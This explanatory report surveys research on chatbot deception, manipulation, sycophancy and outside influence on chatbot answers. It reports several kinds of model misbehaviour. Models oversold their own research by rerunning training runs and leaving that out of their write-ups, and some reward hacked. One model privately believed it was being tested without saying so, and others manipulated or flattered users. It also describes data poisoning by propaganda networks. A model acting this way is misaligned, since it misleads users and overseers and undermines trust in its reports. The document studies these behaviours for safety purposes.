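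Both scores tended to rise with the length of the chain. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini began to contradict themselves when the chain reached 20 people, and Microsoft's weaker Phi-4 at 5. The two scores had a correlation of more than 0.69 across the models. Most of the four models the researchers examined closely tended to supply missing links, but o3-mini tended to deny connections that existed. Newer models generally scored lower, with exceptions such as GPT-4.1, whose ρ was further from zero than GPT-4o's.

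Both scores can also be high when a model has no aim to mislead. Suppose it can trace a short chain but not a long one, and treats every long chain as complete. It will get all the complete long chains right and all the broken ones wrong, then answer the short questions correctly, which gives both scores their highest possible value.

Another experiment in the paper fits this explanation. When the researchers added a message in which the user strongly suspected that a path existed, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B leaned more towards finding one, but they contradicted themselves hardly any more often. The contradictions depended mainly on the length of the chain. The study therefore provides good evidence of systematic errors on ordinary prompts, but weak evidence of lying.

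### Examining internal activity

Researchers can also look for signs of a lie inside the model. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity during honest and deceptive answers. A probe can work on new answers only if lies share some internal pattern. Smith and colleagues expect simple, reflex-like falsehoods to arise in many separate ways, so a probe that detects one kind may miss another.

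*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal when models reward hack, or earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal. This is useful evidence about cheating, but cheating on a task is different from lying about it, and the signal doesn't show why the model cheated.

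A newer approach translates a model's internal activity into sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model. One describes a snapshot of the model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description. Training rewards them for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original snapshot.

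Anthropic used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these cases with other methods. Such checks matter because the training doesn't directly reward a description for being true, only for helping the second copy.

In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that translating a model's internal activity into text was proving practical, but that fully explaining how a model works had proved difficult. Anthropic now bases some monitors of its deployed models on tools that do this translation, but its interpretability team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

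In the supplement case, a reliable tool might show that the model represented the evidence as weak while it wrote "strong", which would establish a knowing falsehood. For strategic deception, Shi and colleagues would also expect the model to represent what the user believes and how it would help to mislead the user.

### The shortage of confirmed lies

To test a lie detector, researchers need answers they know to be lies and answers they know to be honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers have too few confirmed cases of strategic deception. Many existing examples could be role-play, a change of belief or a trained reflex, and a detector that scores well on them might fail on a planned lie.

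One approach is to look for statements the model believes are false, whatever its motive for making them. These are easier to produce than strategic lies, and a detector that found them would catch a strategic liar whenever it said something it believed was false. The detector would also flag harmless falsehoods, and researchers would still have to work out what the model believed and whether fiction counts.

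Labels based on written reasoning are sound for models that write out their plans. Smith and colleagues accept this but point out that such labels can't show whether a detector works on lies the model tells without writing out a plan.

Researchers can also try to give a model a known belief by training it on documents about an invented world. If the model later denied that belief, the denial would probably be a lie. This training doesn't always work, particularly when the belief is implausible, so researchers still have to check whether the model holds it.

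When models carry out real tasks, researchers can compare their actions with their words, but each action also has more possible explanations. Finally, a detector trained on simple lies might also catch complex ones. Smith and colleagues agree that this is possible, but object that nobody can demonstrate it without some confirmed complex lies, and that a company would want that evidence before pausing a product because of an alarm.

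### Models that oversold their own research

A recent case shows how much the four tests can establish outside the laboratory. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time. Epoch compared their results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

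Both models reported better results than this. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs. Results vary by chance, so the best of many runs can make a useless method look good. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's did not mention them.

Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or drew on existing work. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so the main faults were omission and misleading framing.

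The best evidence is the models' written reasoning, in which both recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. This rules out simple ignorance, but it doesn't show why the write-ups contained so little about the reruns. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far the behaviour was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence.

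Both models had the same goal, to beat a strong existing method, so comparing them reveals little about incentives. A better test would be to have each model write up the same results twice, once for a reader who rewards a high score and once for a reader who rewards full disclosure. If a model mentioned the reruns only in the second version, leaving them out of the first would look like a response to the reward. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by Sol on software tasks than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. That makes a response to rewards more plausible, but METR notes that the wording of a test can also affect how much a model cheats.

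In a MASK-style comparison, an evaluator would ask the model in a neutral conversation how many runs it had made and how it had chosen the best one. A frank answer would show that the model could report the reruns. But MASK is designed to detect statements that contradict a model's beliefs, and a write-up that omits the reruns may not contain any.

Internal activity could help show whether the models meant to deceive. A probe for reward hacking might respond during the reruns, but activity while the model writes its report is more informative. If a tool for translating that activity showed that the model represented the reader as likely to be fooled, and left out the reruns for that reason, the case for deception would be strong. Without such evidence, we can conclude at most that both models knew their scores were inflated and failed to say so clearly.

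The problem also appeared in a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Its training data probably included the human paper, and it based its method on a partial copy of the paper's method without mentioning this. It had searched the code it was given for the method's abbreviation, so it evidently had information about the earlier work.

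## How chatbots can manipulate or flatter their users

Suppose an insurer's chatbot is talking to a father who can't decide whether to buy life insurance. It could tell him the death rate for men his age, the price of the policy and what his family would receive. Or it could describe at length how one family lost its home after the father died, and then ask how he would feel if his own children went through the same. Everything in the second answer could be true, but it would tell him almost nothing about his own risk or the value of the policy. It would work by making him frightened and guilty.

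The second answer is manipulation, which influences a person by bypassing or weakening their reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion, a term that covers any attempt to change what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion means offering relevant facts and sound reasons, being open about the aim, and leaving the person free to reject the case. Coercion takes options away, as the insurer would if it threatened to cancel the father's other policies. Nudging changes how the options are arranged, for example by ticking the box for the policy in advance.

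In this scheme, deception is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. A fact-check of the story about the other family would find no errors, so fact-checking alone can't detect manipulation. The definition of manipulation also requires the influence to be deliberate, which is as hard to prove for a chatbot as an intent to deceive. Akbulut and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by giving the model its aim.

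They also separate harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulation always does harm in the process, because it tries to get around a person's judgment. It does harm in the outcome only if it works and the new belief or action is bad for the person. If the father ignores the story, or buys a policy that turns out to suit him, the harm is only in the process.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

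Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments they rated a proposal. In finance they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they compared two fictional supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

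- One group talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model had hidden instructions to argue for one side and to use manipulative tactics.
- Another group also talked to Gemini 3 Pro, but its instructions contained only the hidden goal and told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone.
- The last group read cards that favoured one side, with no chatbot.

Afterwards, participants gave their view again and had a chance to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and they could put part of a small bonus payment towards a campaign, an investment or a trial of the supplement.

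The researchers' counts give the following percentages. "Switched sides" covers only people who began on the opposite side from the chatbot or the cards.

| Subject | Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Public policy | Gave up bonus money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | Switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
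| Finance | Invested bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | Switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health | Gave up bonus money | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Talking to the chatbot changed many more minds than the cards did in finance and policy, but on health it did so only when the model had instructions to manipulate. The chatbot affected people's behaviour less than their beliefs. It clearly affected what people did with their money only in finance, although it also persuaded more people to sign the policy petitions.

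The manipulative chatbot switched a larger share of people on health than on policy. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of the work, King (2026) says the model was least effective on health. That is true in comparison with the cards, but the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

The researchers had an LLM judge check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal, but the two groups did not differ significantly on any policy outcome.

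One reason may be that some tactics backfire. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when it disparaged some group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. The counts are also rough, because the judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of mostly borderline cases.

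Another possible reason is that the conversation itself accounted for most of the persuasion. Someone who moved money to the risky fund may have fallen for a trick or learned something about funds, and the experiment can't show which. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of success "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy.

The laboratory setting could bias the results in either direction. The products were fictional and the sums small, so participants had little reason to be careful. The researchers also told them not to leave the browser window, so they couldn't look anything up. But people may talk to a real chatbot for months and come to trust it. King warns that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Results from one country also don't carry over reliably to another, since participants in India differed from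 those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

### Political persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. In their experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to one of 19 models, which were instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 issues. On average, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points out of 100, compared with people who had no such conversation. In one experiment with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

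The researchers varied the model, its training and its instructions, which allowed them to compare the gains:

| Change | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| For open models, choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, as predicted by another model | 2.3 |
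| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, in place of "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Tailoring political arguments to each voter, which many people fear chatbots will do, had the smallest effect. Providing information was more persuasive, and each additional checkable claim in a conversation went with a gain of about 0.3 points. Instructions to use some well-known psychological techniques, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction.

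Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots' claims tended to be less accurate when the chatbots were more persuasive. They used a model with web search to rate 466,769 claims, and checked a subset of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. With the combination of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, conversations averaged 22 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate.

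The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its inaccurate claims increased slightly but it became no more persuasive.

These results are hard to classify as either rational persuasion or manipulation. Arguing from facts and evidence looks like rational persuasion, and some participants may have had good reasons to change their minds. But nobody can weigh 22 claims in a conversation of about nine minutes, so people may have responded more to the amount of evidence than to its quality. If so, the effect is closer to manipulation, even though no single message contains an obvious trick.

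Participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their pay, but they averaged seven. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to discuss politics with a chatbot at length outside a survey. The models they tested are also old by now. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI can beat expert human persuaders in written conversation. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots can persuade people even when the case they argue is false, as with conspiracy theories.

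### Sycophancy

In these experiments the model tried to change people's minds. A sycophantic model instead agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy falls between error and manipulation, because the model may have the right answer and still agree with a wrong one, without necessarily pursuing any goal.

The usual explanation is training on people's ratings, in which a second model predicts the ratings and its prediction serves as the chatbot's reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that whether this makes the chatbot more sycophantic depends on how agreement and reward vary together in its answers before this training. If each answer either agrees with the user or doesn't, then

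Cov(agreement, reward) = *p*(1 − *p*)(*r̄*<sub>agree</sub> − *r̄*<sub>other</sub>)

Here *p* is the share of answers that agree, and the two *r̄* terms are the average rewards for answers that agree and for all others. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a mistaken user 40% of the time, and agreeing answers average a reward of 0.6 while the others average 0.5. The result, 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.024, is positive, so training will at first make agreement more common. This happens even if raters prefer flattery only slightly, as long as agreement scores higher on average. The proposed remedy is to deduct just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep them from becoming more common.

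Researchers disagree about how much of the problem this explains. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one in all three, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and this preference was often strongest where the user was right. It also varied between groups of raters. When users made invalid moral claims, visitors to an open website for comparing chatbots favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, but raters recruited across five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

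Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three small open models through each stage of training in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Before learning from preferences, a model usually learns to imitate example answers. By the end of that stage, the three models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. Large commercial models may differ, and their developers keep the training secret. But the result suggests that developers also need to look for flattery in the example answers they choose.

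Giving a chatbot information about the user can also make it more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. Chatbot memory features could therefore have the same effect.

### Giving way under pressure

Sycophancy can also appear when a user argues back. Yang and colleagues challenged correct answers to mathematical and medical questions with a series of rebuttals, from simple disagreement to arguments with citations. The finished versions of the three models they tested switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 43% to 68% of cases.

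A University of Arizona team tested seven better-known models in long conversations with repeated false statements and increasingly argumentative prompts. According to University of Arizona News' *Study*, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics. Some alternately accepted and rejected the same false statement within a conversation, so the answer a user got could depend on when they stopped.

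DeepSeek-R1 scored as the most persuadable, but mainly because the researchers couldn't reliably interpret its sarcastic replies. Four of the models corrected their errors every time they had a second chance. All seven are now old, so the study is better evidence of how models give in to persuasion than of how often current ones do.

### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models' advice on personal conflicts, using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The study included only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

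In one experiment, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that researchers had made either sycophantic or not. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Some of the gap may be due to the non-sycophantic version making people doubt themselves. The researchers also measured intentions, not whether anyone went on to apologise.

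Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Developers measure the approval of people like these, so the experiment supports the idea that approval can reward flattery, even if training on preferences isn't the main source of flattery. In another experiment, telling people that the advice came from an AI did not make it less influential.

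### Chatbots that won't say goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. Many make money from advertising, subscriptions or extras, so they gain when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what happens when a user tries to leave. In 1,200 conversations across six popular apps, they had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say goodbye.

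The companions responded with an emotional tactic in 37% of cases. Some tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"). Others appealed to curiosity, for instance by asking if the user wanted to see a selfie.

The researchers then tried the tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The most effective tactic increased activity after the goodbye by as much as 14 times, though this may be a modest amount of time, since people normally do very little after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger kept people chatting, not enjoyment. The tactics also made people more likely to want to quit the app and criticise it to others, so a company that uses them may lose customers in the long run. The study doesn't establish whether the companies wrote these tactics into the chatbots' instructions or the models picked them up in training.

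### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI practices that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

Akbulut and colleagues use a broader test in their own evaluations, counting an attempt to manipulate even if it fails. They reason that researchers can't ethically cause significant harm in an experiment, and that before a model's release they can mainly observe its behaviour. They also argue that small harms to many individuals can add up to a large one for society. But this approach has a weakness, because in their own results the number of tactics poorly predicted how many people changed their minds.

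The same message can fail one test and pass the other. A companion chatbot that makes a lonely user feel guilty about leaving immediately fails a test of process. Under Article 5, a regulator would also need evidence that significant harm had occurred or was likely. Ten lost minutes would probably not be enough, but months of lost sleep might be.

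## How companies, governments and propagandists shape chatbot answers

Some misleading answers serve someone's purpose, even if the chatbot has none of its own. A government may want chatbots to praise its leaders, or a propagandist may want them to repeat a false story about a war. Governments and propagandists can influence an answer at several points, and the evidence they leave differs at each one.

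| Point of entry | Who controls it | What the user sees | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone who publishes a lot of text, and the developer who decides what to keep | Nothing unusual | The model can complete distinctive phrases, and its answers lean differently in different languages |
| Later training | The developer, sometimes under government rules | A refusal, a short answer or an official line | The behaviour remains when someone else runs the model |
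| System prompt | The operator | Usually nothing | Answers change suddenly in one product |
| Retrieved pages | Whoever publishes the pages, and the search service that ranks them | Links, if the chatbot cites its sources | The claim appears on the cited pages and may vanish when search is off |
| Paid placement | The advertiser and the operator | A label, if the operator discloses the payment | Answers favour the companies that pay |

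### State media in the training data

Developers train models on whatever text they can collect cheaply, and governments publish a great deal of text for free. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the influence of such text in China. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and another 198,872 from an official app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, then searched for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text from the web.

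About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese text and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of this material.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave Llama 2, a small open model, extra training on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model called China a democracy, whereas the original model had called it an autocracy.

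Outsiders can't repeat this experiment on commercial models, so the researchers compared answers in different languages, because a model draws more heavily on Chinese text when the question is in Chinese. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance.

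The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, where the press was less free, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Waight and colleagues repeated their main audits on newer models and got similar results. The evidence about commercial models is still indirect, because companies keep their training data secret. The researchers think this influence has so far been an unintended effect of governments trying to persuade newspaper readers.

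The effect may be strongest in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. Developers can remove some of this material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded blacklisted sites and filtered Russian-language text by topic, because Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects.

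### Political censorship in Chinese models

After pre-training, a developer can train a model to avoid a subject or give an approved answer. Chinese developers have a legal reason to do this, because rules issued in 2023 require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release.

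Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even after the researchers excluded refusals.

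One Chinese model falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another described how the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" without mentioning the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. The answer about Liu may be an ordinary hallucination. Decades of censorship have removed a lot of political information from the Chinese web, so the model may have lacked the facts.

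Pan and Xu therefore looked at the overall pattern. The gap in refusal rates between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't just less capable. Asking in English narrowed the gap much less than it should have if Chinese training text were the whole cause. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least often, came out before the 2023 rules took effect, although its academic origins may also explain its openness. The rules explain the pattern better than the alternatives Pan and Xu tested, but the study can't prove that they caused the refusals.

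Auditing a chatbot only in English can miss much of this. NIST, the US government's standards agency, found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. In a separate evaluation, NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models. NIST belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, but Pan and Xu's results are consistent with its findings.

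A company can also block a subject with a filter in its app, without changing the model. But CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia, cites a study that found censorship in DeepSeek-R1 even when it ran outside the company's app, so that censorship must be in the model itself. Products that other companies build on Chinese models may therefore be censored too.

Reports differ on whether those products inherit the censorship. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers struggled to remove it. However, Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a case where a derived model answered differently from the DeepSeek original. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence they existed, while the derived model answered that evidence showed the state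 had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". Whether the censorship persists probably depends on how the developer of the derived model trains it.

Developers elsewhere make political choices too. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* reports that a model's region of origin affects how it rates political figures, partly through local norms and laws. Users can't tell from a refusal alone whether the developer chose it or a government required it.

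### Changes to Grok's instructions

An operator can change a system prompt in minutes, without retraining the model. Such changes repeatedly caused trouble in 2025 for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X.

In February users discovered an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Waight and colleagues cite this admission as an example of direct control over a model's output.

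In July Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a code update, separate from the underlying language model, that had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. The update had been active for 16 hours.

These explanations come from the company, and outsiders can't check who made the changes or why. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, which lets anyone compare versions. This helps only if the published text includes every instruction the model receives. The May change was easy to notice because it affected answers on unrelated subjects. If it had altered only answers about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

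### False stories in bulk

A propagandist who can't change a model or its prompt can still publish pages for it to find. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites unconnected with the newspaper. French officials traced the network to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea, according to *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington. The European Union sanctioned Tigerweb in 2025.

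The network republishes material from Russian state media and Telegram channels. According to Euronews (2026), it has had 370 sites, of which 286 were active in April 2026. Meduza (2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in a single year, and that the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, thinks the network's main goal is probably to influence AI rather than human readers. According to The Cipher Brief, leaked documents from a sanctioned Moscow firm describe a similar aim of shaping what AI systems will later "know" about the war in Ukraine.

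Publishing a story in bulk makes a chatbot that searches the web more likely to find it, and the copies can make one source look like several. Companies that collect web pages for training may also pick up the copies, in which case a future model could learn the story.

Some evidence supports the training route. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Those pages are still a tiny share of the archive, which adds roughly two billion items a month.

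These pages were too recent for the open model that DFRLab tested, so the researchers tried older propaganda. When they gave the model the first sentence of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, it reproduced the rest almost word for word. But it couldn't reproduce articles from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that operation's pages. Reproducing an article shows only that a model has memorised it, not that it would present the claims as true if asked about them.

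### Planted pages or missing ones

The most widely quoted evidence that bulk publishing works comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In March 2025 it reported that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's narratives in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard chose the questions to test those narratives, so the figure doesn't measure how often propaganda appears in ordinary answers about the war.

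Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* describes a narrower test, which the British think tank Demos reported in July 2026. Researchers asked five models, in English, French and German, about 50 narratives from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group. One narrative was that Ukraine uses soldiers' corpses in meat products. All five models cited the foundation as a favourable source.

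The report covers 3,000 responses, according to one of its co-authors (Miller, *AI Manipulation*). Of these, 16.6% endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the reader about the sanctioned source, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. OpenAI objected that its tested model had since been retired and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT.

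These results show that planted pages can reach chatbot answers, but a lack of reliable pages may be the larger problem. Serious newspapers have no reason to cover an invented story about corpses in meat products until it spreads. If someone asks about it before then, a search may return little except the planted page. Researchers call this lack of reliable results a data void.

In tests by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers, models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that none had (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda*). Fact-checkers may tend to choose stories that are easier to refute, which would account for some of the gap.

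GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examined only subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers, but that figure includes answers that attributed the claim to Russia and warned the reader. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all answers.

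GDI also tried blocking 191 known propaganda sites from Claude's searches. These sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 and 13 out of 34). The sample is small, but the result suggests that removing planted pages does little if no reliable page takes their place.

Chatbots can also pick up a falsehood from reliable outlets, even when nobody planted it for chatbots to find. NewsGuard describes a false claim that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran in June 2025. The Telegraph and an Australian news site promoted the story, and chatbots then repeated it as fact.

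### The NPR and NewsGuard test

Search engines have the same weakness, so a fair test should compare them with chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) did this with NewsGuard's help, using 15 recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. Each narrative had two questions, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a monastery in Kyiv and pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, one question was why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots corrected that premise.

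The researchers put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access, and to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. The chatbots clearly debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge it at all in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%, according to Abu-Fadel. The search engines failed to challenge it on 18 of 120 first pages of results, or 15%.

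The remaining chatbot answers were muddled. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The warning that Meta AI couldn't confirm the numbers came only in the sixth paragraph.

The 62 AI summaries above the search results did worse than both. They debunked most of the falsehoods but left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and usually debunked the story, while Bing's appeared for fewer than half and usually didn't.

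The results comparing chatbots with search engines are less certain than they appear. A page of links failed only if every relevant result repeated the falsehood, so someone who clicked the wrong link on a page that passed could still be misled. On the other hand, a quarter of the search pages came from Yandex, a Russian company, which may account for many of the failures. All 300 answers and pages concern the same 15 stories, and all the questions were in English. Google called the questions "rare". That is a fair objection to using the results as a general error rate, but it matters less when comparing tools on the same questions.

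Planted sources may still have had some effect. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The test can't show whether those sites misled Claude or whether Claude cited them because it found nothing better.

### Advertising and paid visibility

Companies can also pay to appear beside an answer. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. It said the ads would be labelled, would appear separately from the answers and would not influence them. The following month, Anthropic said Claude would remain ad-free.

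A label identifies an advertisement but can't show that the chatbot's answer is independent of it. An auditor could test for influence by repeatedly asking for the same product recommendations from accounts with and without advertising, then counting how often advertisers' products appear. If they appeared more often in the accounts with advertising, that would suggest the advertising was affecting the answers.

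Some companies pay consultants in "generative engine optimisation", rather than the chatbot's operator, to make their brands more prominent in chatbot answers. Miller counts more than 50 such consultancies and puts the market at about $1 billion in 2025. Demos' researchers say the work includes writing new pages for language models and changing material on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. The user sees no advertising label because the operator has not sold an advertisement, and the answer may cite a page without any sign that someone paid for it.

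### Telling influence from error

A set of answers can reveal whether someone shaped them, though one false answer rarely does. Ordinary errors should favour different sides on different questions. If each error is equally likely to favour either side, the chance that ten independent errors all favour the same side is 2 × (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 500. Such a pattern is good evidence of bias, but it doesn't prove that anyone intended it, because the training text may lean the same way. Control questions help here, as they did in Pan and Xu's study.

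A sudden change in a chatbot's answers is easier to connect to a decision. Full Fact's method of asking the same questions every day could reveal such a change, but each question needs several attempts each time. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken a village called Volnoye, the answers ranged from "no evidence" to a statement that it had. Comparing one answer from before a date with one from after it could therefore show a change where there was none. If the shift appears in repeated attempts, the auditor still has to rule out a new model or new events as the cause.

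Comparing products that run the same model can help show why a chatbot refuses a question. If a company's app refuses but the downloaded model answers, the restriction is probably in the app's system prompt or a filter. If both refuse, it more likely comes from the model's training. Turning off web search can help check for planted pages in a similar way, because a claim that then disappears probably came from the search.

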